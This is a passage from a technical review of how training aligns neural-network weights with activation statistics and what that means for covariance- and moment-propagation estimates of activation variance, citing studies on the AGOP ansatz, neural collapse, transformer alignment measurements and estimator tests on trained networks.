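In trained networks K can be far from the identity. Beaglehole, Mitliagkas and Agarwala trained a network to fit x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ + x₃x₄ + x₄x₅ + x₅x₁ from inputs that also included many irrelevant variables. The standard deviation of K's eigenvalues was 5.9 times their mean, yet WᵀW and the AGOP had a similarity of 0.93. Replacing K with a matrix that had the same eigenvalues but random eigenvectors reduced the similarity to 0.53. The eigenvectors of K must therefore have aligned with the left singular vectors of W, which are the directions in which the layer's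 outputs vary if its inputs are isotropic. Beaglehole and colleagues found the same effect on CelebA.

To see how the alignment develops, they measure the correlation between W̄ᵀW̄ and W̄ᵀKW̄, where W̄ = W − W₀ is the change from the initial weights W₀. This centred correlation isolates the part of the alignment that training creates. It was consistently higher than the ordinary correlation in fully connected networks, a convolutional network and the attention layers of a small GPT model, especially early in training and in deeper layers. In most of their experiments, the ordinary correlation later rose to match it as the learned part of the weights became larger than the initial part.

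The first step of training shows why the centred correlation starts high. Let rₚ be the derivative of the loss with respect to the output on example p, with its sign reversed. The first step changes the weights by a multiple of the sum of rₚgₚxₚᵀ, so that

- W̄ᵀW̄ is proportional to the sum, over all pairs p and q, of rₚr_q (gₚ·g_q) xₚx_qᵀ.
- W̄ᵀKW̄ is proportional to the same sum with gₚᵀKg_q in place of gₚ·g_q.

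In matrix form, the first sum uses the tangent kernel and the second uses its square, which has the same eigenvectors. If all the gₚ are equal, the kernel and its square are proportional, and both sums reduce to the outer product of a single vector with itself, the sum of rₚxₚ. For a linear target and an initial output of zero, this vector has the direction Σb from the earlier examples. The step that establishes the ansatz therefore also aligns the weights with the variance of the data, unless the inputs are isotropic.

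Beaglehole, Mitliagkas and Agarwala prove that this initial correlation approaches 1 for an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer, when the inputs are uniform on a high-dimensional sphere and the target has a linear part. Such inputs have equal variance in every direction, so this alignment causes no error in the estimate of the first layer's total variance.

The result is not universal. They also constructed data sets with 1,024 examples in 1,024 dimensions on which the initial correlation is low, and their theory closely predicted the measured values. They could also make the ansatz hold more closely by changing the optimiser so that each layer's update had a fixed size, large in the first layer and small in the others. On the sum-of-products task, this brought both correlations close to 1 even with large initial weights, whereas ordinary training from large weights left WᵀW close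 to the identity.

### Where the ansatz fails

Non-linear networks can violate the ansatz even when they fit the target perfectly. In an example from Tansley and colleagues, the target is ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂). A network with two hidden neurons can represent it by giving each neuron one input, so that W is the identity matrix. If the inputs fall in the four quadrants equally often, the AGOP has 1/2 on the diagonal and 1/4 off it, because each neuron is active half the time and both are active a quarter of the time. Its eigenvalues are 3/4 and 1/4, which no positive power makes equal, so no positive power of the AGOP is proportional to the identity.

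The failure has a larger effect on variance estimates when the inputs are correlated. Suppose they are Gaussian with variance 1 and correlation 0.9. The same weights still fit the target, and since they stretch all directions equally, the independence prediction is exact. But both inputs are positive about 43 per cent of the time, which makes the output much more sensitive to their sum than to their difference. The ansatz would therefore imply a true variance 1.5 times the independence prediction for α = 1/2, or 1.8 times for α = 1.

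Adding a third neuron with weights (1, 1) and no influence on the output makes the ansatz hold exactly, with α = 1. The network still computes the same function, so its output alone doesn't determine WᵀW. Weight decay would shrink the unused neuron's weights to zero and restore the counterexample.

Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues (2025), in *The Features at Convergence Theorem*, derive an alternative that must hold wherever training with weight decay converges. They start from the condition that Kuzborskij and Abbasi Yadkori also used:

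γW + the average of (∂ℓ/∂z)hᵀ = 0.

Multiplying on the left by Wᵀ turns ∂ℓ/∂z into the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's input, and so

WᵀW = −(1/γ) × the average of (∂ℓ/∂h)hᵀ.

Unlike the AGOP, this average includes the layer's inputs as well as a sensitivity, and it needs no exponent. In five-layer ReLU networks trained to convergence on MNIST and CIFAR-10, it generally matched WᵀW better than either the AGOP or Ziyin and colleagues' earlier version, which uses loss gradients. The match was poor for most of training, though, and improved sharply only near the end, so this average doesn't approximate WᵀW well in a network whose training stops early.

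Boix-Adsera and colleagues also constructed a task on which the ansatz fails almost completely. The target is 0.02x₁x₂ + x₃x₄, and nearly every example is the same point, (1, 1, 0, 0). In the other one in 100,000 examples, each input is 0, 1 or 2 at random. At the common point, the output is sensitive only to x₁ and x₂, so these dominate the AGOP. But the x₃x₄ term has a coefficient 50 times as large, and computing it requires most of the weights. After training a network with quadratic activations, they measured a cosine similarity below 0.068 between the AGOP and WᵀW, compared with 0.994 for their own formula.

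Here the ansatz would give the wrong sign for the variance error. In the limiting case of the theorem, where the common point and the small coefficient become more extreme, the AGOP's main direction has 0.57 times the average input variance, so under the ansatz the independence prediction should be too high. The true variance is instead 1.43 times the prediction, because the smallest weights that fit the target lie along x₃ and x₄. The data are artificial, but someone estimating rare events would worry about rare inputs that need large weights.

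### Neural collapse

Classifiers provide more direct evidence that trained weights amplify some variation and suppress the rest. The covariance of a layer's inputs is Σ = Σ_W + Σ_B, where the within-class part Σ_W describes how examples differ from their class mean and the between-class part Σ_B describes how the class means differ from one another. Late in training, the last layers' representations of examples from the same class often become nearly identical. Researchers call this neural collapse and measure it by the ratio tr(Σ_W)/tr(Σ_B), which falls towards zero.

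A linear classifier shows how sensitivity could cause the collapse. The AGOP of f(x) = βᵀx is ββᵀ. If f fits every training label y exactly, multiplying a training input x by this matrix gives ββᵀx = βy, which is the same for all examples of a class.

Beaglehole, Súkeník and colleagues tested which part of a trained layer lowers the ratio. They wrote each weight matrix as W = USVᵀ. The factor SVᵀ holds the singular values and right singular vectors, the same information as WᵀW. U only rotates the result, which leaves both traces unchanged, so any change in the ratio must come from SVᵀ or the ReLU. They measured the ratio before SVᵀ, after it, and again after U and the ReLU, in five fully connected layers. The networks were perceptrons, or VGG and ResNet image classifiers with such layers added at the end, trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN house numbers. Most of the fall in the ratio came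 from SVᵀ, while the ReLU contributed little.

This result uses the weights and activations directly, so it doesn't depend on the ansatz. Attributing the suppression to the AGOP relies on the ansatz, and the correlations of 0.74 leave room for other influences. All the networks started from small weights, which favours large learned changes. With larger initial weights, more of the random orientation might remain after training.

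The independence prediction cannot reproduce the fall in the ratio of within-class to between-class variance. It multiplies the variance in every direction by the same factor, tr(WᵀW)/d, which leaves the ratio unchanged. If the true ratio falls by a factor of 16 at some layer, the predicted ratio is 16 times too high.

Consider a layer with 512 inputs and ten classes. Suppose the class means differ along nine directions, where the weights have a squared stretch of 4, and all the within-class variation lies in the other 503, where the squared stretch is 0.25. If each kind of variation has a total variance of 10 at the input:

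| | True variance after the weights | Independence prediction | True / predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between classes | 40 | 3.2 | 12.7 |
| Within classes | 2.5 | 3.2 | 0.79 |
| Total | 42.5 | 6.3 | 6.7 |

Because the layer suppresses within-class variation, the prediction for that part is too high, but the predicted total is still far too low. The total would be too high only if the nine class directions held less than 9/512, or 1.8 per cent, of this layer's input variance, which is unlikely in late layers. *Representation Alignment in Neural Networks* (2021) reports that training aligns the leading directions of a network's representations with the labels, more strongly in later layers, and that random networks show little such alignment.

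The effect can be very large in the penultimate layer. Ziyin and colleagues note that earlier work on neural collapse suggests WᵀW is proportional to the average of hhᵀ in that layer. If ten class means are centred on zero and spread evenly over nine of 512 dimensions, with no variation within the classes, the true total is 512/9, or about 57, times the prediction.

Underestimating between-class variance makes the classes look closer together than they are, and overestimating within-class variance makes each class look more spread out. Both errors overstate how often the classes overlap. Suppose a class is Gaussian and, before the layer, its mean is two within-class standard deviations from the boundary with another class. An estimate that leaves the ratio of within-class to between-class variance unchanged puts 2.3 per cent of the class on the wrong side. If the layer reduces that ratio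 by a factor of 16, the distance becomes eight standard deviations and the probability falls to about 6 in 10¹⁶.

With the right Σ, covariance propagation would calculate the variances after the weights correctly, but its estimate after the ReLU can still be wrong because a collapsed layer is far from Gaussian. For example, a neuron that separates one of ten equally common classes from the rest might have a pre-activation of 0.9 for that class and −0.1 for the others, which gives a mean of zero and a variance of 0.09. After a ReLU the true variance is 0.073, but a Gaussian with the same mean and variance would give 0.031, so the estimate entering the next layer is less than half the true value.

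## Measured alignment between weights and activations in transformers

Most of the trained networks described so far are image classifiers or small multilayer perceptrons. The most direct measurements of alignment in transformers come from research on how to choose a large model's learning rate by tuning it on a narrower model. The learning rate controls how much the weights change, but training stays stable only if the activations don't change too much, so the researchers had to work out how large Wx becomes when training has adapted W to x.

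### Sums that grow like √n and sums that grow like n

A pre-activation in a layer with n inputs is a sum of n products wⱼxⱼ. The typical size of this sum grows like √n if the products have random signs, because they mostly cancel, and like n if they all have the same sign.

With n = 4,096, weights of size 1/64 and inputs of size 1, every product has size 1/64. The sum is typically about 1 if the signs are random, and 64 if they are all equal. Assuming independence can therefore make the estimated activation 64 times too small and its estimated variance 4,096 times too small. Even if only 51 per cent of the products are positive, their average contributes 1.28 to the sum, more than the typical size of the random part.

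The optimiser Adam changes each weight by roughly the learning rate, regardless of the gradient's size. In a network of width n, one update therefore changes a pre-activation by an amount proportional to √n if the update is not aligned with the layer's inputs, and to n if it is fully aligned. To keep this change constant as the network gets wider, the learning rate has to shrink like 1/√n in the first case and 1/n in the second. Going from width 256 to 4,096, for example, means dividing it by 4 or by 16. The maximal update parameterisation (μP), a widely used set of scaling rules, assumes full alignment.

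### Alignment over the course of training

Everett, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Exponents Across Parameterizations and Optimizers*, tested this assumption on language models. They define the log alignment ratio of a layer with n inputs as

A = logₙ [ rms(Wx) / (rms(W) · rms(x)) ],

where rms is the root mean square of the entries. A is 0.5 if the weights are independent of the inputs and 1 if every row of W points along x. Rearranging the definition shows that the squared length of Wx is n²ᴬ⁻¹ times the independence prediction. For n = 4,096 this gives:

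| A | Activation size / prediction | Squared size / prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 2.3 | 5.3 |
| 0.7 | 5.3 | 28 |
| 0.8 | 12 | 147 |
| 0.9 | 28 | 776 |
| 1 | 64 | 4,096 |

"Scaling Exponents Across Parameterizations and Optimizers" reports experiments on tens of thousands of transformers with eight blocks, trained on web text at 14 widths from 128 to 16,384. The largest had 26.8 billion parameters. The paper tracks the alignment measure A at widths 1,024, 2,048 and 4,096, for three optimisers and four parameterisations. A parameterisation is a rule for scaling initial weights and learning rates with width.

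A started at 0.5, the value expected for random weights, and changed considerably during training. With Adam, it stayed at or below 0.8 in the MLP layers. It peaked higher in the readout layer, which turns the last activations into a score (a logit) for each possible next token. The peak there was between 0.7 and 0.8 in two of the parameterisations and above 0.9 in the other two, one of which was μP. In these last two, the readout matrix starts very small, so the first few updates dominate it. A fell back to a moderate level as updates accumulated, perhaps because a sum of many updates is less aligned with the current inputs than each update was when the optimiser made it. With stochastic gradient descent with momentum, the measurements were unstable and mostly showed little alignment.

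Everett and colleagues concluded that the full-alignment assumption "may be overly conservative", but their learning-rate experiments gave mixed evidence for this. With Adam, rules that assume full alignment kept the best base learning rate almost constant across widths in three of the four parameterisations. Rules that assume no alignment did not, although they gave slightly lower losses in most parameterisations.

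The errors in the right-hand columns of the table are calculated from A rather than observed, because neither Everett and colleagues nor the later groups discussed below ran a weight-based estimator. Their measurements also concern the size of activations, which depends on both the mean and the variance. The inputs to a layer can have a large mean, especially after a non-linear function, and an estimator that tracks means would calculate the mean's contribution to Wx correctly. The true error in the variance could therefore be much smaller than the table implies.

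The measurements also don't settle whether the error grows with width. Everett and colleagues found similar values of A at all three widths. If A were exactly 0.7, the squared size would be 16 times the prediction at width 1,024 and 28 times at width 4,096. But if it stayed at 16 times the prediction, A would fall only from 0.70 to 0.67 between those widths, which would be hard to notice because the curves vary so much between layers and training steps. This matters for cumulant propagation, whose main advantage over sampling is that its error shrinks as the network gets wider.

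### Separating the initial weights from the updates

Let W₀ and x₀ be a layer's weights and inputs at initialisation, and ΔW and Δx the changes that training has made to them since. The current pre-activations are

Wx = W₀x₀ + W₀Δx + ΔWx.

Only the first term, W₀x, is certain to have no alignment. In hidden layers, μP assumes full alignment for ΔWx alone, whereas A describes the total. Haas, Bordt and colleagues (2025), in *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Large Learning Rates under Standard Width Scaling*, object that A therefore cannot test the assumption. Under μP, the entries of a hidden layer's W₀ are about 1/√n in size, and those of ΔW about 1/n. At n = 4,096, with inputs of size 1, a fully aligned ΔW contributes about 1 to each pre-activation, as much as W₀ does. If the two contributions are uncorrelated, the squared size of the pre-activations doubles while rms(W) hardly changes,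 which raises A only to 0.54.

This objection matters for choosing learning rates, but less for predicting activations. A weight-based estimator uses the whole of W, so it has to get the total right, and here the independence prediction would be half the true value. Similarly, in the earlier rank-one example, a tiny change to the weights had a large effect on the variance. An A close to 0.5 is therefore weak evidence that the independence prediction is accurate.

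Because of the term W₀Δx, a layer's weights can stop being independent of its inputs even if those weights never change. Gradients reach earlier layers by passing backwards through W₀, so those layers learn to move x in directions to which W₀ responds. Suppose one gradient step changes x by a multiple of W₀ᵀg, where g is an error signal unrelated to W₀. If W₀ is Gaussian with n inputs and m outputs, the average squared length of W₀Δx is about 1 + n/m times the independence prediction. This factor is 2 for a square hidden layer. For n = 4,096, it is about 4,100 for a readout with a single output, but only 1.13 for a readout with 32,000 outputs, about the size of Everett and colleagues' vocabulary.

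Theories of width scaling ignore constant factors, so they treat the hidden layer as unaligned despite the factor of 2. They treat the readout as fully aligned because n grows while m stays fixed. But in a variance estimate, a factor of 2 in every hidden layer would be a serious error.

Haas and colleagues measured alignment in GPT-style transformers by dividing the size of ΔWx by the largest size ΔW could produce from any input with the same norm as x. They did the same for W₀Δx, using W₀ and the norm of Δx. Alignment sometimes fell during training, but even after about 2,000 batches it hardly depended on width. They concluded that μP's assumptions hold reasonably well. They attributed the success of large learning rates instead to cross-entropy, the usual loss for language models, which tolerates very large logits, unlike mean squared error.

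Their measure cannot replace the ratio of true to predicted variance. If a matrix stretches all directions equally, every input scores 1, and the independence prediction is exact. If ΔW instead has 64 equal nonzero singular values and n = 4,096, an input along one of the corresponding right singular vectors also scores 1, but the squared size of ΔWx is 64 times the prediction. Haas and colleagues chose this measure because the root mean square of ΔW depends on how many directions the updates have accumulated, but a variance prediction has to take that number into account.

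### Single updates and the effect of batch size

Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer in Practice*, compare how well the whole weight matrix and its latest update align with the activations. They measure alignment as the norm of Wx divided by the norms of W and x, averaged over a batch as a root mean square. Squaring this measure and multiplying by n gives the ratio of the true squared norm of Wx to the value predicted by independence. For independent weights, the measure is 1/√n. μP assumes that the alignment of a single update doesn't shrink with width, so it should be about √n times that of the weights.

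For LLaMA-style language models with 20 blocks, trained on about 20 billion tokens, the independence assumption predicts a factor of about 45 at width 2,048 and about 11 at width 128. The assumption held only briefly at the start of training, and by the halfway point the measured factor was close to 1 in every layer at both widths.

Their explanation is batch size. An update computed from one example is perfectly aligned with that example's input. In a batch of B examples, each example's own contribution competes with interference from all the others. If the examples are unrelated, each interfering term is weaker by a factor of √n, but together they add up to about √B times one such term. Interference therefore dominates when B is much larger than n. These models used about a million tokens per batch, so each token's own contribution was negligible. (Perfect alignment with the one example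 that produced an update would in any case reveal little about other inputs, which are what an estimator has to average over.)

Examples can also reinforce one another. In a simplified model, Kosson and colleagues find that the squared alignment of an update is approximately

1/n + 1/B + φ/(1 + φ),

where φ is the ratio of signal to noise in the gradient, meaning the squared length of the average gradient relative to its typical squared deviation. For n = 2,048 and a million tokens, φ = 0 makes the squared response to the update equal to the independence prediction, while φ = 0.01 makes it 21 times as large. In this model, the inputs get their signal from a shared direction, and at φ = 0.01 that direction has about 21 times the average variance. The alignment thus comes from a high-variance direction, as it did in the single layer trained by gradient descent.

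The model also implies that updates lose their alignment once noise dominates the gradient, but this result assumes that the noise is equally strong in all directions. Real inputs vary more in some directions than in others, and even noisy updates favour those high-variance directions, so alignment could level off above the value expected for independent weights and data.

A factor of 1 means that the latest update and the whole matrix are about equally aligned with the inputs, but it doesn't measure how strongly. Kosson and colleagues say that their results fit Everett and colleagues' no-alignment case particularly well, and that the alignment of the whole matrix stayed closer to its initial value in the language models than in image classifiers. This is the most encouraging evidence here for independence-based estimates, but it describes the average over a layer, and the estimates could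 still be far off for individual neurons.

The initial random weights can't keep a layer close to independence for long. With the learning-rate schedule and weight decay in these runs, they would have shrunk to about 6 per cent of their original size by the halfway point. The rest of the matrix is a sum of updates, which depend on the training data. If the matrix's average response still matches the independence prediction, training produced that match, and the proofs for random weights don't guarantee it.

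Haas and colleagues and Kosson and colleagues reach different conclusions partly because Haas's group studied all the updates added together, while Kosson's studied one step at a time. *Learning Rate Transfer in Normalized Transformers* (2026) assumes an intermediate degree of alignment for a design that keeps weight vectors at a fixed length. It scales the hidden learning rate as n to the power −3/4, which corresponds to sums that grow like n to the power 3/4, and reports that the best learning rate then stays the same across widths. At n = 4,096, such a sum is 8 times the value under independence and one-eighth of the value under full alignment.

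### The effect of normalisation layers

Without normalisation, alignment that multiplies activations by 5 or 10 in each layer could make them enormous after dozens of layers. The transformers in these studies prevent this by normalising each activation vector before it enters an attention or MLP block. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of the vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation. RMSNorm, a simpler version, only divides the entries by their root mean square. Both then multiply each entry by a learned factor called a gain.

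An estimator that models the normalisation also benefits from it. Even if its estimate of the total variance is far too low, dividing by the estimated size brings the total back to the right value. However, the division applies the same factor to every direction, so the proportions between directions stay wrong. In the aligned four-dimensional example, the outputs of the layer vary as follows along its four output directions:

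| Output direction | True variance | Predicted variance | True, rescaled | Predicted, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 32 | 10 | 3.82 | 2.67 |
| Second | 1 | 2.5 | 0.12 | 0.67 |
| Third and fourth, each | 0.25 | 1.25 | 0.03 | 0.33 |
| Total | 33.5 | 15 | 4 | 4 |

*The prediction keeps only the trace of the input covariance. The last two columns rescale the total variance to 4, or 1 per entry.*

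The totals now agree, but the prediction is 30 per cent too low along the first direction and 11 times too high along the third and fourth. The estimate for a neuron in the next layer that responds only to the third direction would have the full error. Checking an estimator by the average size of normalised activations would not reveal these errors.

The table divides every vector by the same typical length, whereas a real normalisation layer divides each vector by its own length. The difference is small if the variance is spread over many directions, because the length then hardly varies. When one direction dominates, as it does here, the layer makes the first coordinate close to +2 or −2 for most inputs, so its distribution is far from Gaussian. Normalising each vector separately can also change the proportions, as it did in Delisle and Tan's measurements of Pythia-160M.

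Normalisation doesn't control every size in the network. Each block adds its output to the residual stream, and the next normalisation acts on the sum. Suppose the stream has variance 1 and a block adds an uncorrelated output with variance 4, but the estimator assumes the output's variance is 1. The block then contributes 80 per cent of the sum's variance, while the estimate is 50 per cent. Normalisation rescales the whole sum, so it doesn't correct this error. Kosson and colleagues found that when weight decay changed the size of the query weights, training adjusted the gains to keep the attention queries at a stable size. Because each block had only one gain vector, training could not also stabilise the size of the block's output.

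Haas and colleagues likewise note that normalisation layers and Adam correct most mis-scaled signals but not all. The logits are an important exception, because no normalisation layer follows the readout matrix. Softmax converts logits into probabilities based on the differences between them, so an error in their size changes the probabilities. If A is 0.7 at width 4,096 and none of the alignment comes from the mean, the independence prediction underestimates the logits by a factor of 5.3. If there are two possible tokens and their true logits differ by 5.3, the model gives the more likely token a probability of 99.5 per cent, while the estimate gives it 73 per cent.

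## Moment propagation tested on trained networks

The work measuring alignment in transformers included no estimator that predicted activations from weights. Other researchers have run such estimators on trained networks and compared the results with sampling. Most wanted to know how uncertainty about a network's input affects its output. The tests differ in which statistics the estimator keeps.

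### Where errors can enter

Gabriel Wu (2025), in *Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks*, gives a way to separate the sources of error. (This Wu is not the lead author of the paper on cumulant propagation.) A deduction-projection estimator alternates between deductions, which are exact calculations, and projections, which replace the current distribution with the closest member of a simpler family. Because the deductions are exact, every error starts at a projection.

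Covariance propagation approximates the distribution of activations with the closest Gaussian, which is the one with the same mean and covariance. Gast and Roth's variance-only method uses only Gaussians whose variables are independent. Running both methods on the same network shows how much error comes from dropping covariances. Any error that covariance propagation still makes must come from activations that are not Gaussian.

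This separation works only if the activation step is accurate. Wright and colleagues checked their series for two ReLU neurons whose pre-activations have variance 1 and correlation 0.5. The largest error in the covariance of the activations was 0.020 with one term of the series and 0.0004 with four.

### Variances alone against full covariance

Kuang and Lin (2026) make the most direct comparison in *Exact Gaussian Moment Matching for Residual Networks*. They derive exact formulas for the covariances after several activation functions, including ReLU, then compare their method with a mean-field version that uses the same formulas but sets the covariances between neurons to zero after every layer.

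Their networks have three inputs and one output, with either 5 hidden layers of 400 neurons or 20 hidden layers of 100. They combined these two shapes with ten types of layer and with random or trained weights, except for four combinations that they did not train. They drew one network for each of the remaining 36 and gave it Gaussian inputs with variance 0.01, 1 or 100 in every direction. They computed the ground truth from 20 quasi-Monte Carlo runs of 65,536 inputs each.

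In many of these cases, the mean-field method predicted too narrow an output distribution. Kuang and Lin's example is a wide, trained network with sine activations and inputs of variance 0.01. They explain the error with a simpler network, in which m hidden neurons all copy a single input of variance 1 and the output is their average. The output equals the input, so its variance is 1. The mean-field method treats the m copies as independent and gives a variance of 1/m, which is 400 times too small for 400 neurons.

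This is an extreme case of alignment. The hidden layer varies along only one principal component, and the output weights point along it. If half of the output weights were negative, the output would always be zero, but the mean-field estimate of its variance would still be 1/m.

The experiment is weaker evidence about training, for three reasons:

- The trained networks learned very little. Each fitted ten random points whose targets had no relation to the inputs. In 30,000 steps at a learning rate of one in a million, the optimiser can move a weight by about 0.03, while the initial weights have a standard deviation of 0.07 in the wide networks and 0.14 in the deep ones. (Training ran longer only if the loss was still above 10⁻⁸.)
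- The inputs vary equally in all directions, so alignment can cause an error only between later layers.
- Random weights alone can produce large errors here. All 400 neurons in the first layer depend on the same three inputs, which makes them strongly correlated before any training. When the input variance is small, the network is nearly linear, and the true variance of a random second-layer neuron is roughly the mean-field estimate times a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom, divided by three. The true variance is then more than twice the estimate about 11 per cent of the time, and less than half of it about 32 per cent of the time.

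With one network per combination, a narrow estimate in a trained network could be due to chance. Separating chance from an effect of training would require measuring many networks, each before and after training.

In a filtering problem, dropping covariances caused a more complete failure. Kuang and Lin (2025), in *Assumed Density Filtering and Smoothing with Neural Network Surrogate Models*, trained a network to imitate the Lorenz system, a chaotic model of atmospheric convection with three variables. The task was to track all three from occasional noisy measurements of one. A Kalman filter does this by predicting the state and the measurement, then correcting the state by

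(covariance of state and measurement / variance of measurement) × (actual measurement − predicted measurement).

The mean-field method sets that covariance to zero for every network, so the measurements never change the estimate. This failure therefore doesn't depend on how training oriented the weights. With full covariance, the filter's root-mean-square error was 9.8, compared with 71 for a filter that approximates the network as linear around the current estimate.

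### When training hides the error

Good results from a network trained with an approximate method don't show that the approximation is accurate. Gast and Roth used variance-only propagation during training, so the network could compensate for errors in the estimate. Kuang and Lin's 2026 paper gives an example in which a model multiplies a standard Gaussian by a number a. The true variance of the result is a², but the model's formula gives 2a. If the data have variance 9, training sets a to 4.5. The formula then gives 9, matching the data, but the model's output actually has a variance of 20.25.

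To avoid this problem, Kuang and Lin used sampling to train their Bayesian neural networks, whose weights are random variables, and evaluated the analytic methods afterwards. On 11 regression data sets, they compared their exact formulas with one to five terms of Wright and colleagues' series. The exact formulas came closest to the sampled predictions.

These networks are properly trained, but they are a weak test of the effect of ignoring covariance. Each prediction starts from a fixed input, so the only uncertainty is in the weights, which the method treats as independent of each other. With one hidden layer, no two hidden neurons share an uncertain quantity, so their covariance is zero and propagating only the variances would lose no information.

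### The error that remains with full covariance

Wright and colleagues tested covariance propagation on a convolutional network trained to classify MNIST handwritten digits. They took a test image, added Gaussian noise with a random covariance matrix, and estimated the mean and variance of each of the ten outputs. They repeated this 200 times and compared each estimate with 75,000 samples. The other method they tested, published by Bibi and colleagues in 2018, approximates the network with a simpler piecewise-linear one.

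| Network | Weights | Covariance propagation | Piecewise-linear method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, 4 layers | Random | 1.010 | 1.155 |
| Fully connected, 8 layers | Random | 1.016 | 1.067 |
| Convolutional, 4 layers | Random | 1.007 | 1.222 |
| Convolutional, 8 layers | Random | 1.009 | 1.184 |
| Convolutional, MNIST | Trained | 1.001 to 1.009 | 1.38 to 1.73 |

*Sampled variance of the output divided by the estimated variance, averaged over 200 trials. The last row gives the range over ten outputs.*

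On the trained network, covariance propagation's variance estimates were within 1 per cent of the sampled variance on average, at least as close as on the random networks. Its estimates of the means were equally good. Non-Gaussian activations therefore caused little error in this test.

In a trained network, the piecewise-linear method gave only 58 to 72 per cent of the sampled variance. Wright and colleagues suspect that this large underestimate comes from simplifying the network. An error that appears after training is not by itself evidence that an estimator ignored the alignment between the weights and the data.

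The test also avoids two difficulties. Training can align weights with the directions in which digit images vary, but Wright and colleagues drew the noise covariance at random, so there was no reason to expect the first layer to be aligned with it. And noise around one image has a much simpler distribution than the whole set of images, in which the ten digits form separate clusters.

Covariance propagation is more accurate when inputs vary little, and a bound that Kuang and Lin proved in their 2026 paper helps explain why. The bound limits the method's error for any fixed weights, trained or random. If the standard deviation of a Gaussian input falls by a factor of 10, the bound falls by a factor of 10,000. The error of a linear approximation of the network generally falls by only a factor of 100. The theorem requires smooth activation functions, which excludes ReLU. Its constants depend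 on the size of the weights and multiply from layer to layer, so the bound may be of little use for a deep network with large weights.

For inputs that vary a lot, the Gaussian assumption can fail badly even when there is no covariance to ignore. Kuang and Lin construct a network with one neuron per layer. The first neuron outputs 2 if a standard Gaussian input is positive and 0 otherwise, so its output has mean 1 and variance 1. The second neuron outputs 1 if its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, and the result is multiplied by 100. The second neuron's input is never more than 2, so the final output is always 0. But a Gaussian with mean 1 and variance 1 exceeds 3 with a probability of 2.3 per cent, so the method gives a mean output of 2.3 and a standard deviation of 15.

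Classes in the data produce similar two-valued neurons, but an estimator can avoid some of the error by treating each class separately. Fischer, René and colleagues (2022), in *Decomposing neural networks as mappings of correlation functions*, study how trained, fully connected networks transform the mean and covariance of each class. They chose these statistics because the mean squared error depends on nothing else. If class t has probability p(t), output mean μₜ and output covariance Σₜ, the loss is

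the sum, over all classes t, of p(t) × [tr(Σₜ) + ‖μₜ − target‖²].

For the earlier neuron that separates one class in ten from the rest, a single Gaussian gave a variance of 0.031 after the ReLU, but the true variance is 0.073. Treating the classes separately gives an activation of 0.9 for that class and 0 for the others, and combining the two groups gives the correct variance.

On MNIST, Fischer and colleagues found that the networks' classification performance depended largely on how means and covariances changed from layer to layer. Corrections from higher cumulants mattered most in the first layer. The raw data can be far from Gaussian, while later neurons often sum enough activations to make their pre-activations closer to Gaussian. This is encouraging for covariance propagation on real data, but loss and accuracy are coarser tests than the variance of each neuron. Two errors can cancel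 in a loss, and a classifier's accuracy may not change even if its estimated variances are wrong by a factor of two.

Fischer and colleagues also built a data set in which the classes differ only in their third and higher cumulants. A method that starts from each class's mean and covariance can't distinguish them, whatever the network's weights are. Suppose one class has inputs of +1 or −1 with equal probability and the other has standard Gaussian inputs. Both have mean 0 and variance 1. A neuron that computes ReLU(x − 1) always outputs 0 for the first class and averages 0.083 for the second, but covariance propagation gives 0.083 for both.

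### Training a network on the estimate

An estimate computed from a network's weights changes smoothly with them, so gradient descent can minimise it directly. Minimising it is a demanding test of the estimator, because the weights stop being random as soon as training begins.

Wu and colleagues tried this on distillation, in which a student network learns to reproduce the outputs of a teacher. Their method, mechanistic distillation, uses covariance propagation instead of sampling to estimate the loss, which was the average squared difference between the two networks' outputs. Both networks had 16 Gaussian inputs and 4 hidden layers, with 16 neurons per hidden layer in the teacher and 8 in the student. The teacher's weights were random.

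To calculate it, they joined the two networks into one, with a copy of the same input for each half. For a teacher output A and a student output B, the propagated statistics then give

E[(A − B)²] = (E[A] − E[B])² + Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B).

Mechanistic distillation and ordinary stochastic gradient descent each ran for 256 steps. Ordinary gradient descent used 36 random inputs per step, which made the computation per step about equal. Mechanistic distillation worked well but was slightly less efficient than ordinary gradient descent.

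Wu and colleagues suggest that this may be because their methods have good guarantees only for random networks, not partly trained ones. They also point out that sampling errors are independent from step to step, so they tend to cancel over many updates. The propagated estimate has no random error, but its bias can push the weights in the same direction at every step.

The formulas suggest one source of bias. The algorithm approximates the covariance of two different neurons with a single term, which is least accurate when the neurons are closely correlated. In a successful student, some neurons become closely correlated with the teacher's. Suppose a student neuron perfectly matches a teacher neuron, each has a mean-zero pre-activation with variance 1, and each network outputs its neuron's activation. The true loss is 0, but the estimate is 0.34 + 0.34 − 2 × 0.25 = 0.18. Shrinking the student's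 output lowers the estimate, which reaches its minimum when the output is 18 per cent too small.

This bias comes from cutting off the series, so it would remain even if the weights were not aligned with any high-variance direction. Exact covariance formulas would remove it in the example. The experiment compared only training efficiency, so it doesn't show how much of the difference came from this bias, from non-Gaussian activations or from other changes training made to the weights. The approximations are also less accurate to begin with at widths of 8 and 16 than in wide networks.

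Other small experiments show that such estimates can guide training. According to Wu and colleagues, Fischer and colleagues also trained small models on losses computed from the statistics of each class, including on MNIST. Gabriel Wu used a deduction-projection estimator to improve the accuracy of a small recurrent network on an algorithmic task. Accuracy on a fixed set of inputs changes only when a prediction changes, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and gradient descent can't improve it directly, but the estimated accuracy has a useful gradient. In these experiments, the estimates often worked better as a training target than cross-entropy, the usual substitute for accuracy.

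This success is consistent with the distillation result. Moment propagation's estimate is biased, but it can still beat cross-entropy because cross-entropy is a different quantity from accuracy. In distillation, it lost to an unbiased estimate of the loss itself.

### Measuring activations and extrapolating

Another approach, called activation extrapolation, is to run the trained network on ordinary inputs, measure its activation statistics, and use theory only for outcomes too rare to appear in the sample. Gabriel Wu developed it with Jacob Hilton. They used it to estimate the probability that a small transformer language model produces a particular rare output on inputs drawn from a precisely defined distribution.

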